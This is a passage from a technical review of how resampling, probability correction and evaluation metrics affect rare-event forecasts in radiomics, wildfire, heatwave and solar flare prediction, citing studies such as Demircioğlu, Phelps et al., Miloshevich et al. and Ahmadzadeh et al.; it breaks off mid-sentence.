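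Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the effect by running seven resampling methods on 15 radiomics data sets, once inside the cross-validation and once before it. Radiomics predicts diagnoses or outcomes from numerical features of medical images, usually with few patients and hundreds or thousands of features. Oversampling before cross-validation inflated the AUC by as much as 0.34 and recall by as much as 0.33. It also made the Brier score look better by up to 0.18, so a calibration check on the same contaminated data would not have revealed the problem. Undersampling before cross-validation inflated the AUC by at most 0.04.

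In a further experiment, Demircioğlu generated random points with random labels, so no model could do better than guessing. The AUC was about 0.5 when SMOTE was applied inside the cross-validation loop, but reached 0.90 when it was applied beforehand. The bias grew by roughly 0.1 for each unit of the imbalance ratio until it neared its maximum. Rare-event forecasts are therefore the most exposed to this bias, although none of the 15 real data sets had a ratio above 4.

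Of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that Demircioğlu reviewed, five appear to have resampled before splitting the data. A study of lung metastases in thyroid cancer, with 212 cases among 9,738 patients, illustrates the problem. It resampled before training and reported an AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu attributes most of that difference to leakage. Undersampling before the split is still a mistake, because it balances the test data and so exaggerates precision. Overlapping time windows can also put nearly identical cases on both sides of a split, a problem in solar flare forecasting.

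### Outcomes without a size

All of these studies forecast yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a tumour was malignant or whether a patient died, so large-event recall cannot be computed from them. In the ovarian data, borderline tumours counted as malignant along with invasive ones, so a model that found mainly borderline tumours would have scored as well as one that found the same number of invasive cancers. None of the studies tested base rates below about 1%, which is well above the rates of many natural disasters.

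The algebra also applies to large events, as long as the model's ranking of cases stays the same. Undersampling multiplies every case's odds by the same factor, whatever the size of the event that follows. A forecaster who adjusts the threshold to match will therefore raise the same alarms with or without undersampling, and catch the same large events. Resampling did change the ranking for the support vector machine and the random forests, so their recall of large events could have risen or fallen.

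Resampling by event size, which none of the clinical studies tried, can change how a model ranks cases, which moving a single threshold cannot do. Suppose one case has a 2% chance of a small event and no chance of a large one, while another has a 1% chance of a small event and a 0.5% chance of a large one. A model that predicts the chance of any event ranks the first case higher, at 2% against 1.5%. If the forecaster uses each large event ten times in training and each small event once, the first case's weighted total is still 2, but the second's becomes 1 + 5 = 6, so the second case now ranks higher.

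Andersen and colleagues counted any glucose reading below 70 mg/dL in their intensive care data as an event, but the readings also show how low each patient's glucose fell, and doctors regard a reading below 54 as more serious. With about 68,000 events, researchers could check whether the forest trained on undersampled data, which had a higher AUC but a lower PR-AUC, detected more or fewer of these more serious events.

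## Wildfires and heatwaves: correcting probabilities after undersampling

Fire agencies decide where to place crews and equipment partly by how many fires they expect in each area. Wildfire occurrence models estimate the probability of a fire in each small square of a region on each day, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of fires. If undersampling has inflated the probabilities, this total will be too high even if the model ranks the squares well by risk, so modellers who undersample need a reliable way to correct the probabilities.

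On such a fine grid, fires occur in less than 0.1% of cases, as Phelps, Woolford and Lizotte (2024) note in *Challenges calibrating machine learning models when predicting rare events*. Undersampling makes a data set of millions of cases manageable, and many modellers also believe that it stops a classifier from performing poorly on the fires. After undersampling, they usually apply the inverse formula from the clinical studies, which needs only the sampling rate, the share of non-events kept for training.

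Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford tested this procedure in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, using fires started by people in the Lac La Biche region of Alberta. Each case was one 10 km by 10 km square on one day, and about one in 1,700 training cases (0.06%) had a fire. They trained random forests of 500 trees on data from 1996 to 2011, with 15 predictors such as temperature, humidity, the dryness of the ground and the length of road in the square. They kept 1%, 4%, 7% or 10% of the non-events, which left between 17 and 167 non-events for each fire. They also varied the number of randomly chosen predictors a tree could consider at each split, from one to all 15.

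After correction, the 60 forests should have predicted roughly the same number of fires for 2012 to 2016, but the highest total was more than 40% above the lowest. The totals rose with the sampling rate and with the number of predictors tried at each split, two settings that modellers choose for other reasons. For example, *Proof of Concept* (2026), a study of wildfire risk and firefighting demand, tried sampling rates from 5% to 100% and kept the one with the best validation score.

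### Why the formula fails for random forests

The formula fails for a different reason in balanced random forests, which draw a new balanced sample for every tree. If there are $N$ events, each tree's sample consists of $N$ draws from the events and $N$ from the non-events, both with replacement. A particular event is left out with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37% when $N$ is large. Each sample therefore contains only about 63% of the events, whereas the formula is meant for samples that contain them all. Non-events are so numerous that few are drawn twice, so the sample contains nearly $N$ different ones. The formula therefore divides the odds by too much, which by this reasoning makes the probabilities of rare events about 37% too low.

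This argument counts each case once, however many times it appears in the tree's sample. If every copy counted as a separate case, the classes would be equal in size and the formula would hold. Phelps and colleagues leave the effect of copies to later work, but copies probably matter little in trees that keep splitting until every branch contains a single class.

An ordinary random forest avoids this problem because the modeller undersamples once, and every tree then draws from the reduced data. Each tree leaves out about 37% of each class, so the ratio between the classes matches the formula's assumption. The Alberta models were ordinary random forests, but they still failed.

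The problem arises partly because the correction formula is nonlinear. With a sampling rate of 3%, two squares at 50% each become 2.9% each, for a total of 0.06 expected fires. Two squares at 10% and 90% also average 50%, but they become 0.3% and 21%, for a total of 0.22. More spread-out forecasts therefore give a higher total after correction. When more predictors are available at each split, the trees use the same ones more often and their predictions become more similar, which pushes the forest's forecasts towards 0 and 1.

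The researchers confirmed this with simulated data. They compared a random forest with two candidate predictors at each split to one with ten. Before correction, the two had almost the same average forecast, and their highest forecasts were 0.952 and 0.984. The formula reduced these maximums to 0.373 and 0.649 and made the second forest's average forecast 4.9% higher than the first's. The problem should appear in other data too, because it comes from the formula and a well-known property of random forests.

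The effect of the sampling rate seems to come from the trees themselves. In the simulation, where the true probabilities were known, single trees forecast too many events when events were rare in the training data.

| Base rate in the training data | Average forecast divided by average true probability |
|---|---|
| 49.8% | 1.00 |
| 30.5% | 1.04 |
| 16.0% | 1.11 |
| 6.1% | 1.19 |
| 2.1% | 1.23 |
| 0.2% | 1.16 |

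A higher sampling rate leaves fires rarer in the training data, so the trees overpredict more, and the formula doesn't correct this. This contradicts the common belief that trees are biased against the rarer class. *Towards understanding the bias in decision trees* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2025) attributes some of that belief to classifying at a threshold of 0.5. That threshold can prevent even a perfect model from ever predicting the rare event, as it would have done with Finley's tornadoes.

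They also prove that a tree can overpredict. Suppose that one of $n$ cases is an event and that the predictors are uniformly distributed and unrelated to the outcome. The tree has to separate the event from the non-events. If the event lies between non-events on the predictor that the tree uses, this takes two boundaries, and the region between them covers on average $1/(n+1)$ of the range. If the event has the highest or lowest value, the tree needs only one boundary, but the region extends to the end of the range and covers on average $1.5/(n+1)$. With a single predictor, the two possibilities average out to $1/n$, the true base rate. With several, the tree picks a predictor on which the event is highest or lowest whenever there is one, so the larger region occurs too often and the average exceeds $1/n$.

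With ten cases, the theorem's formula gives an estimate that is 7% too high for two predictors and 35% too high for fifteen. With a thousand cases and fifteen predictors, the estimate is only about 1% too high. The proof shows how overprediction can arise, but it does not explain why the simulated trees got worse as events became rarer.

The results from the fire data are also less consistent than those from the simulation. With only 11 predictors, the predicted number of fires seemed to fall as the sampling rate rose. Forests built with another software package predicted far fewer fires when each split considered few predictors. At a sampling rate of 0.1%, some forests predicted more than twice as many fires as occurred, although the training data still contained more non-events than fires. The researchers could not explain these results. A modeller therefore cannot predict whether the corrected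 total will be too high or too low.

### Learning the correction from data

Phelps and colleagues recommend replacing the formula with a method that estimates a model's errors from cases with the original class mix. They suggest beta calibration, which is a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, or a modified Platt scaling. They expect these methods to work better on random forests trained on undersampled data, but did not test this.

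Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) argue for modifying Platt scaling in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*. If a model has learned the undersampled data perfectly, the real log-odds are the model's log-odds plus a constant. Modellers often apply Platt scaling by fitting a straight line to the model's probabilities instead of its log-odds, so it cannot reproduce this constant shift. The modified version uses the log-odds and replaces the line with a smooth curve.

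They compared the methods on invented models with known faults. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for a base rate of 2.1% and a million recalibration cases.

| Fault of the model | Inverse formula | Usual Platt scaling | Modified Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Forecasts too close to 50% | 1.30 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
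| Forecasts too close to 0% or 100% | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Random errors | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

No method does better than the formula when the model is perfect, but when the model is bad, the formula's error can reach nearly three times the base rate. The modified method is close to the best in every row. The usual version suits models whose forecasts are too close to 50%, so after recalibration such a model can look better than a perfect one and mislead anyone choosing between them.

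Fitting a flexible curve accurately requires enough events. With 100,000 cases and a base rate of 0.22%, or about 220 events, the modified method had an error of 0.045 points for the perfect model, compared with 0.018 points for a straight line fitted to the log-odds. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) raises the same concern about Californian fires, since only 2% of the wildfire days in its data were extreme.

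The formula also assumes that the modeller dropped non-events at random. Mesogeos, a wildfire data set, has two non-fires for each fire, and the non-fires come only from places more than 62 km from any ignition. *AI4Fire* (2026) used it to test the fire probabilities given by large language models, whose prompts did not mention that a third of the cases were fires. Raising the odds to match this share cut the proprietary models' expected calibration error from 0.119–0.279 to 0.050–0.116. The correction helped even though its assumption was partly false, but forecasting the average fire frequency for the calendar month had a lower error, 0.037.

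### Fires that grow large

The Alberta models forecast whether a fire starts, regardless of its size. As with the clinical models, applying the inverse formula to both the probabilities and the threshold cannot change which events a model catches, large or small.

*Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (2026) trained models to forecast classes of fire risk with several loss functions, the penalties for error that training minimises. None of the models fully captured the highest classes. Loss functions that accounted for the order of the classes at least raised forecasts for the most severe cases to the middle class, which the standard loss function failed to do. The study concludes that a model can catch the most critical cases only by also overestimating the risk of some less critical ones.

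Filtering the data can make large fires look common. *A Nationwide Benchmark for Wildfire Initial Attack Failure Prediction* (2026) evaluates predictions of which American fires will escape the first crews sent to put them out. Few fires escape, but among the test fires that satellites detected, 161 of 303 (53%) did, because satellites miss most small fires. Testing a model only on these fires would give balanced classes, but a dispatcher also has to judge the fires that satellites miss.

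Merging neighbouring grid cells raises the base rate without adding any fires, much as merging hours into days does. In California, *PyroAdapt* (2026) counted a grid cell as burning if any cell within 0.4 degrees of it burned, which raised the base rate for 2022 from 0.9% to 6.1%.

### Fortnight-long heatwaves in a simulated climate

Heatwave forecasters can generate data with climate models. Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, used 8,000 simulated years from PlaSim, a simplified model that runs about 100 times faster than the leading ones. They held the climate fixed at roughly that of the 1990s and measured the heat from day $t$ onwards as

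$$A(t) = \frac{1}{T}\int_t^{t+T} \frac{1}{|D|}\int_D \left(T_{2m} - \mathbb{E}[T_{2m}]\right)\,d\vec r\,dt',$$

where $T_{2m}$ is the air temperature two metres above the ground, $\mathbb{E}[T_{2m}]$ is its normal value for that place and date, $D$ is France and $T$ is 14 days. A heatwave starts on day $t$ if $A(t)$ exceeds the size threshold. Their main threshold was about 2.75°C above normal, which 5% of summer days exceeded.

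This is temporal aggregation by the mean, so three very hot days in an otherwise mild fortnight may not count as a heatwave. The researchers chose it because many of the most damaging recent heatwaves, including those of 2003 in western Europe and 2010 in Russia, lasted two to five weeks. The averaging also makes events look more numerous than they are, because neighbouring days share 13 of their 14 days of weather. The data contain about 31,000 heatwave days but far fewer separate heatwaves.

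The researchers trained convolutional neural networks, which look for local patterns in images, on maps of temperature, soil moisture and atmospheric pressure. They kept every heatwave day and a tenth of the other days, which left 1.9 other days for each heatwave day. They then corrected the predicted probabilities with the inverse formula.

They judged the forecasts with the logarithmic score $S$, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred. They converted this to a skill score, $1 - S/S_0$, where $S_0$ is the score for always forecasting the base rate, so a perfect forecast scores 1. With all three kinds of map, the networks scored 0.455 for heatwaves starting on the day of the forecast. Without the temperature maps, they scored 0.445 for that day and about 0.19 for heatwaves starting 15 days later.

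Networks trained with and without undersampling had the same scores within the margin of error, while undersampling cut memory use and training time about tenfold. The correction therefore seems to have worked better here than for the Alberta forests. But the score is not very sensitive to errors in the total number of heatwaves predicted. Always forecasting 6% when the base rate is 5% lowers the score by only about 0.005, half the reported margin of error, so the networks could have predicted 20% too many heatwaves without much effect on their scores.

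### Raising the size threshold

*Deep Learning-based Extreme Heatwave Forecast* (Jacques-Dumas, Ragone and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives recall at three levels of severity. They used 1,000 simulated years and a similar 14-day average of surface temperature over France. They trained on 900 years with two non-events per event, tested on the other 100 without undersampling, and repeated this 40 times.

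They trained some networks from scratch at each level and others by transfer learning, in which training starts from an already trained network. The network for the top 2.5% started from the one for the top 5%, and the one for the top 1.25% started from the one for the top 2.5%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between yes-or-no forecasts and outcomes. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts with no skill.

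| Size threshold | Base rate | Training | Recall | False positive rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.08°C | 5% | From scratch | 70% | 7.6% | 0.44 |
| 3.70°C | 2.5% | From scratch | 38% | 7.7% | 0.37 |
| 3.70°C | 2.5% | Transfer | 64% | 4.4% | 0.40 |
| 4.23°C | 1.25% | From scratch | 15% | 4.7% | 0.29 |
| 4.23°C | 1.25% | Transfer | 59% | 2.7% | 0.35 |

Transfer learning appears to quadruple recall for the most extreme heatwaves, but the figures for training from scratch are inconsistent. A recall of 15% and a false positive rate of 4.7% at this base rate give an MCC of about 0.05, far below the reported 0.29. At the middle level, the recall and false positive rate give an MCC of 0.17, not the reported 0.37. The figures for transfer learning are consistent. The reported MCC for training from scratch is the best from ten passes through the data, so the recall figures may come from a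 different pass. The rise in MCC from 0.29 to 0.35 is probably a fairer measure of the benefit, and it is about as large as the variation between runs.

The MCC also falls as events get rarer, even if a network's recall and false positive rate stay the same. A recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 7.6% give an MCC of 0.44 at a base rate of 5% but only 0.25 at 1.25%. The transfer networks lost little skill as measured by the TSS, which fell from 0.62 for the original network to 0.60 and then 0.56 as the size threshold rose.

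Undersampling also seemed to help. For the most extreme heatwaves, the transfer networks had an MCC of 0.18 without undersampling and 0.35 with two non-events per event. Networks trained from scratch on fully balanced data had an MCC of only 0.09. In the later study, neither undersampling nor transfer learning changed the score for probabilities. Miloshevich and colleagues see no contradiction, because the two studies measured different things. Undersampling may have helped the earlier networks only because their decision threshold stayed fixed, as in the clinical models. The later study also had eight times as many simulated years, so transfer learning from milder heatwaves was less necessary.

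Miloshevich and colleagues also raised their size threshold to 3.91°C, which 1% of days exceeded, and kept a twentieth of the non-events. The score was almost the same as for the milder heatwaves, but they call this an accident. The score is relative to a constant forecast at the base rate, whose logarithmic score is 0.199 when the base rate is 5% and 0.056 when it is 1%. Similar scores therefore do not show that the hotter events were as easy to forecast, and the researchers do not report recall for them.

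The networks scored lower when they had fewer heatwaves to learn from. The full training data covered 7,200 years and contained about 28,000 heatwave days at the 5% level. With 800 years and about 3,100 heatwave days, the score was up to about 10% lower. With 100 years and fewer than 400 heatwave days, it was nearly halved. Pressure maps of the whole Northern Hemisphere worked best with 800 years or more of data, but with 100 years the networks did better with maps of only the North Atlantic and Europe.

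Detailed reconstructions of real weather covered about 70 years at the time. At the 1% level, 70 summers would contain only about 54 heatwave days, many from the same few heatwaves. Neither undersampling nor transfer learning adds extreme examples, but transfer learning lets a network reuse what it has learned from milder heatwaves, which helps if the extreme ones develop in the same way.

### Simulating new extremes

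A longer simulation does add extreme examples, but simulating several once-in-a-millennium heatwaves this way takes a great deal of computation. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed. They trained an emulator, a fast neural network that imitates a climate model, on 100 years of PlaSim output. They then started 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July and paused them at intervals so the emulator could forecast how hot the target week in August would be in each one. At each pause, an algorithm duplicated simulations with hotter forecasts and ended others, and the remaining simulations continued in PlaSim.

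Duplicating a simulation differs from repeating events in training data because each copy develops its own weather and can produce a heatwave not already in the data. When the algorithm estimates probabilities, it corrects for how it selected the simulations, much as the inverse formula corrects for undersampling.

For week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, this method gave accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations did so only up to about once in 50 years. The method produced examples of a once-in-10,000-years heatwave over 100 times more efficiently than ordinary simulation, but was only about ten times more efficient at estimating the probability of the rarest French heatwaves.

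On its own, the emulator gave the wrong frequency for heatwaves that occur about once a decade, even with 50,000 runs. It could still identify which simulations were heading for extreme heat, which was all the algorithm needed. The frequency error is a reason for caution about extremes that come from emulators alone. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) reports simulated heatwaves well outside the range of conventional forecasts over nearly a third of the world's land. Such heatwaves may be possible, but their frequency in an emulator is not a reliable guide to their real probability.

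Emulators can also need steering to produce the rarest events. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) studied hot and dry extremes in the Pacific Northwest, and only 2 of 16 ordinary runs contained any example of the most extreme event.

Lancelin and colleagues propose using their simulated heatwaves to train better emulators, but they have not yet shown that this improves forecasts of the largest events. They also leave open how closely PlaSim's extremes resemble real ones. *An Interpretable Latent Space reveals changing dynamics of European heatwaves* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence from another model. A neural network trained on climate simulations to compress and reproduce weather maps did about as well on reconstructions of real weather, without retraining, and the same four types of heatwave appeared in both datasets. That test covered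 recognizing weather patterns, which is easier than forecasting a heatwave two weeks ahead.

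## Solar flares: balancing classes when the largest are the rarest

Climate researchers can simulate extra heatwaves, but flare forecasters depend on the flares that satellites have recorded since the 1970s. A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun, usually from an active region, where the magnetic field is especially strong and complex. The flare's X-rays reach Earth in about eight minutes and can black out high-frequency radio on the sunlit side. The eruptions that accompany many large flares can also disturb power grids and expose astronauts to dangerous radiation.

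Forecasters grade flares A, B, C, M or X by their peak X-ray brightness. Each class starts at ten times the brightness of the one before, and class X has no upper limit. The brighter classes are much rarer. *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model* (Ahmadzadeh, Aydın and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the solar cycle of 1996 to 2008, about half of all active regions produced at least one C-class flare, about 10% an M-class flare and fewer than 2% an X-class flare. Most forecasters count M and X flares together as events and everything weaker as non-events. This gives a classifier more events to learn from, but most of them are M flares.

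### Three ways to undersample the same data

SWAN-SF, a public data set for testing flare forecasts, covers 4,075 active regions over about nine years. It divides each region's history into overlapping 12-hour windows, one starting every hour, with 24 measurements of the magnetic field. Each window's label is the class of the strongest flare in the 24 hours after it ends, so the data set aggregates flares over time by taking the maximum. For each window that precedes an M or X flare, about 60 precede no flare. For X flares alone, the ratio is 800:1.

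The data come in five partitions, each from a different period. Partition 3 covers roughly October 2013 to March 2014, when the Sun was active, so it has only about 20 non-events for each event. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues describe three ways to balance it.

| Windows in Partition 3 | X | M | C | B | A or no flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 160 | 1,152 | 3,350 | 108 | 22,236 |
| Natural mix kept | 160 | 1,152 | 171 | 5 | 1,135 |
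| Classes matched to X | 160 | 160 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Classes matched to M | 1,152 | 1,152 | 768 | 768 | 768 |

All three schemes produce equal numbers of events and non-events. The natural-mix scheme keeps every event and cuts all the weaker classes by the same factor. Matching to X cuts the M windows to the number of X windows, which discards 86% of them and leaves 638 of the original 27,006 windows in all classes. Matching to M is only partly undersampling, because it uses each X and B window about seven times.

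These are counts of windows, not flares. A single flare can fall within the 24-hour forecast periods of up to 24 consecutive windows, so the 160 X windows could come from as few as seven flares.

### What balancing did to the score

Ahmadzadeh and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM) on one partition and tested it on another, for all 20 ordered pairs of partitions. They used the last value of each magnetic measurement in the window as input and left the test data unbalanced.

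| Treatment of the training data | Mean TSS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Undersampling, classes matched to X | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Oversampling, classes matched to C | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Class weighting | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The three treatments differ by little more than the variation between pairs. Undersampling did as well as class weighting even though it discarded nearly all the data. Neighbouring windows are so similar that most of them add little information, which helps explain this result. The oversampling result is harder to interpret, because that scheme also dropped 85% of the windows without a flare.

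All three treatments clearly beat no treatment, but part of that gain may come from a shift in the decision threshold. An SVM raises an alarm when a case falls on the event side of its boundary, and a forecaster can shift that boundary without retraining. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues did not try this on the untreated SVM, so their experiment cannot separate better learning from a more suitable threshold. Undersampling may have both improved the learning and shifted the threshold, since it greatly improved the SVM's ranking of cases in the simulated clinical data.

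In a separate comparison of the three undersampling schemes, keeping the natural mix did somewhat better than matching the classes to X or M. The researchers attribute this to the matched schemes removing many quiet windows, which are easy to classify, and so making the problem harder. But the test data were the same for every scheme, so the difference must come from what the SVM learned. Windows without a C or B flare make up 87% of the non-events in Partition 3 but only a third after matching. Training on the matched data therefore gives C flares more influence on the decision boundary than they have on the test score.

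The matched schemes also raise the weight of X flares relative to M flares by a factor of seven. A forecaster might well choose to resample by event size in this way to catch more X flares, even if it meant missing more M flares. But the researchers scored M and X windows together, so X-class recall is unknown for every treatment.

The combined score is a poor guide to X-class recall because X windows make up only 12% of the events in Partition 3. Raising X-class recall from 50% to 90% would add only about five percentage points to overall recall, and a small drop in M-class recall could cancel that gain. The natural mix therefore does better on M and X flares together, but it might do worse on X flares alone.

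Ahmadzadeh and colleagues recommend class weighting where the algorithm allows it, and otherwise undersampling with the natural mix. They tuned the SVM once and used those settings throughout, which could have put some treatments at a disadvantage. How they rescaled the measurements mattered nearly as much as balancing. Mean TSS was 0.60 when they rescaled the training and test partitions together but 0.27 when they rescaled each separately, because the Sun's magnetic activity changes over its 11-year cycle. A real-time forecaster cannot know the extremes of a period still under way, so 0.60 is probably optimistic.

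### Overlapping windows and missing weak flares

Two consecutive windows from the same active region share 11 of their 12 hours of measurements. If an analyst randomly assigns windows to training and test data, almost every test window has a near-copy in the training data. In ten-fold cross-validation, about 99% of test windows have at least one of their two immediate neighbours in the training data. This leak resembles the one caused by oversampling before cross-validation, but it occurs even without oversampling.

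To measure the effect, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues trained and tested the class-weighted SVM on random, non-overlapping subsets of the same partition. The mean TSS was 0.92, compared with 0.60 when the test windows came from a different partition. This gap of 0.32 is about three-quarters as large as the gain from undersampling. They note that some published flare models have a TSS of 0.9 or more, while well-known earlier studies reached about 0.6. They suspect that flawed data preparation explains some of the highest scores.

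Analysts can prevent this leak by taking training and test data from different periods or different active regions. Both options have drawbacks, as Sun, Bobra and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles*. Different periods may fall in different phases of the solar cycle, while different regions may be on the Sun at the same time and influence each other's flares.

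Test data can also be too easy because the analyst left out the difficult cases. Sun and colleagues counted a window as an event if an M or X flare followed within 24 hours, but as a non-event only if the region produced no flare of any class in the 24 hours before or after the forecast. In the more recent of their two data sets, this excluded 26,977 windows followed only by weak flares, more than nine times the number of events. They wanted a clear contrast between the classes, and they had good reason to doubt the labels near the boundary, since a C9.9 flare is nearly as strong as an M1.0. But a working forecaster has to cover those regions too, and they are the easiest to confuse with regions about to produce a strong flare.

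Sun and colleagues also undersampled the test data to equal numbers of events and non-events, although events made up only 3.4% and 4.1% of the two original data sets. They wanted the test data to have the same class mix as the training data, and they note that researchers often neglect the bias that arises when the two differ. Random undersampling of the test data leaves the expected TSS unchanged but inflates precision.

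Ahmadzadeh, Kempton and colleagues (2019) had already warned in *Challenges with Extreme Class-Imbalance and Temporal Coherence* that flare models are comparable only if they use the same sampling method. The omission of weak flares shows that their test data must also match.

### Equal TSS, very different false alarms

Two models can have similar TSS values on the same test data and still differ greatly in false alarms. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues give the example of two models tested on 100 events and 5,000 non-events.

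| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 500 |
| Correct negatives | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| TSS | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 100% | 15% |
| Heidke skill score | 0.887 | 0.235 |

Model B catches ten more events but also raises 500 more false alarms. These changes cancel out in the TSS because there are 50 non-events for each event.

The Heidke skill score (HSS) compares the number of correct forecasts with the number expected from the same number of alarms placed at random. It is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

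$$\text{HSS} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{expected by chance}}{\text{total} - \text{expected by chance}}.$$

Model A makes 5,080 correct forecasts, and 80 alarms issued at random would give about 4,923, so its HSS is 157/177. Model B makes 4,590 correct forecasts, compared with about 4,433 by chance, so its HSS is 157/667. Both models make about 157 more correct forecasts than chance, but Model B scores lower because its chance baseline leaves room for 667 more correct forecasts, compared with 177 for Model A.

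The weakness of the HSS is that it changes with the base rate. If Model B kept its recall of 90% and false positive rate of 10%, its HSS would rise from 0.235 to 0.72 at a base rate of 20%, and to 0.80 on balanced data. A forecaster can therefore use the HSS to compare models on the same cases, but not to compare one model's score in a quiet year with another's in an active year.

The two scores can also lead to different conclusions about how to build a model. When Ahmadzadeh and colleagues replaced the last value of each measurement with statistics for the whole 12 hours, the TSS improved but the HSS did not change significantly. Whether a region's history helps a forecaster therefore depends partly on how much false alarms matter.

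### The official US forecasts

The SWAN-SF models forecast each active region separately, but satellite operators and airlines usually want a forecast for the whole Sun. The US Space Weather Prediction Center, part of NOAA, publishes separate probabilities of at least one M-class flare and at least one X-class flare for each of the next three days. Its forecasters start from the historical flare rates of similar sunspot groups and adjust them using their judgement.

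*Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (Camporeale and Berger, 2025) compares these probabilities with what happened on 9,828 days. M-class flares occurred on 2,021 days (20.6%) and X-class flares on 254 (2.6%), an imbalance ratio of 38:1 for X-class flares. The ratio is much lower than in SWAN-SF partly because a single X-class flare anywhere on the Sun makes the whole day an event.

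The baselines needed almost no computation. Persistence forecasts a flare tomorrow if there was one today. Three statistical models used only the sunspot number and the number of days since the last flare of the class in question. Another baseline averaged the others' forecasts. The table shows results for X-class flares one day ahead. Each threshold is the one that gave the highest TSS, except those for the first row and persistence.

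| Forecast | Threshold | Recall | Precision | TSS | HSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.50 | 8% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Official | 0.05 | 93% | 7% | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Persistence | – | 21% | 21% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 69% | 6% | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Average of baselines | 0.26 | 84% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.06 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the official forecasts caught about 20 of the 254 days with an X flare, while persistence caught about 53. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 raised the official forecasts' total to about 236 and their TSS by 0.53, with no change to how the forecasters made their predictions. Undersampling raised the SVM's TSS by less, 0.43. The SVM is a different model with different data, but the comparison shows why an experiment on balancing should also test a lower threshold.

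With the best threshold for each method, the official forecasts had the highest TSS, and their AUC of 0.87 was also higher than the best baseline's 0.80. Camporeale and Berger's conclusion that the official forecasts do not outperform the simple baselines is therefore too harsh. Persistence did have a better HSS at both thresholds in the table, but neither threshold was chosen to suit the HSS, and the official forecasts might have scored better at one between them.

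The low best thresholds are weak evidence of poor calibration, although they have been interpreted that way on the assumption that a well-calibrated forecast does best at about 0.5. That assumption holds for accuracy, but the best threshold for the TSS is the base rate. The official forecasts had their highest TSS at 20% for M flares, which occurred on 20.6% of days, and at 5% for X flares, which occurred on 2.6%. Forecasters choose from a fixed list of probabilities on which 2% and 5% are adjacent, so these thresholds are close to what good calibration would produce. The X-class forecasts above 20% are better evidence of a problem, because flares followed them less often than the forecasts implied. The one-day M-class probabilities were generally well calibrated.

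The official forecasts also had the best Brier score for M flares. They scored 0.11, about a third lower than the 0.164 that a constant forecast of 20.6% would score. Persistence scored 0.18, which is worse than the constant forecast.

Persistence still does fairly well because flares cluster. After a day with an M flare, another followed the next day 57% of the time, compared with about 11% after a day without one. The difference between these frequencies, 0.46, is the TSS of persistence for M flares. For X flares, the frequencies were 21% and about 2%. A model can therefore get a respectable score by learning only that active periods tend to continue, so forecasters need to compare models with persistence as well as with random guessing.

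But persistence cannot forecast the first flare after a quiet spell. Of the 254 days with an X flare, 66 followed more than 30 days without one, and persistence missed them all. With a threshold of 5%, the official forecasts caught 56 of the 66, but also raised 1,257 false alarms on the 6,992 other days that followed such a quiet spell. Camporeale and Berger consider the ten misses unacceptable for human spaceflight, because an unexpected X flare could kill an astronaut outside a shelter. More than 95% of the warnings were false, which could also lead mission planners to ignore them.

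They found the reverse problem in the three days after an X flare, when astronauts need to know whether it is safe to go outside. The forecasts correctly predicted 150 of the 151 days with another X flare, but gave a correct all-clear on only 38 of the 614 days without one. The TSS for this period was 0.06. Much of this failure comes from keeping the threshold at 5% when the base rate had risen to 20%, because almost any sensible forecast would then exceed the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced more all-clears, but the counts do not show how many X flares it would have missed.

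Much of the overall TSS comes from distinguishing quiet periods from active ones, which is easier than predicting which day of an active period will have an X flare. A single threshold for the whole solar cycle can therefore score well overall but be nearly useless during the active periods that matter most to users.

### Keeping only the strongest flare of each day

Kadakol, Deshmukh and Bendre (2026), in *SHAPE*, changed the class balance by keeping only the strongest C, M or X flare from each day and removing days with no flare of at least class C. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, to forecast the flare class of the next remaining day from the previous 12.

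Taking the daily maximum would normally preserve the size of each day's strongest flare, but the network's inputs include only the flare's letter class, coded as 10 for C, 100 for M and 1,000 for X, so an X1 flare and an X9 flare have the same value. Several X flares on one day also count as one.

Removing the quiet days changes the forecast target from tomorrow's flare to the strongest flare on the next day with at least a C flare. That day may be tomorrow or some weeks away, and a user cannot know in advance which. Similarly, twelve days of data can cover 12 calendar days when the Sun is active but several weeks when it is quiet.

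The researchers tested the network on the 100 most recent days in the reduced record, counting M and X flares as events. They give a Brier score of 0.235 for always forecasting the base rate. If the base rate is $p$, this score is $p(1-p)$, so

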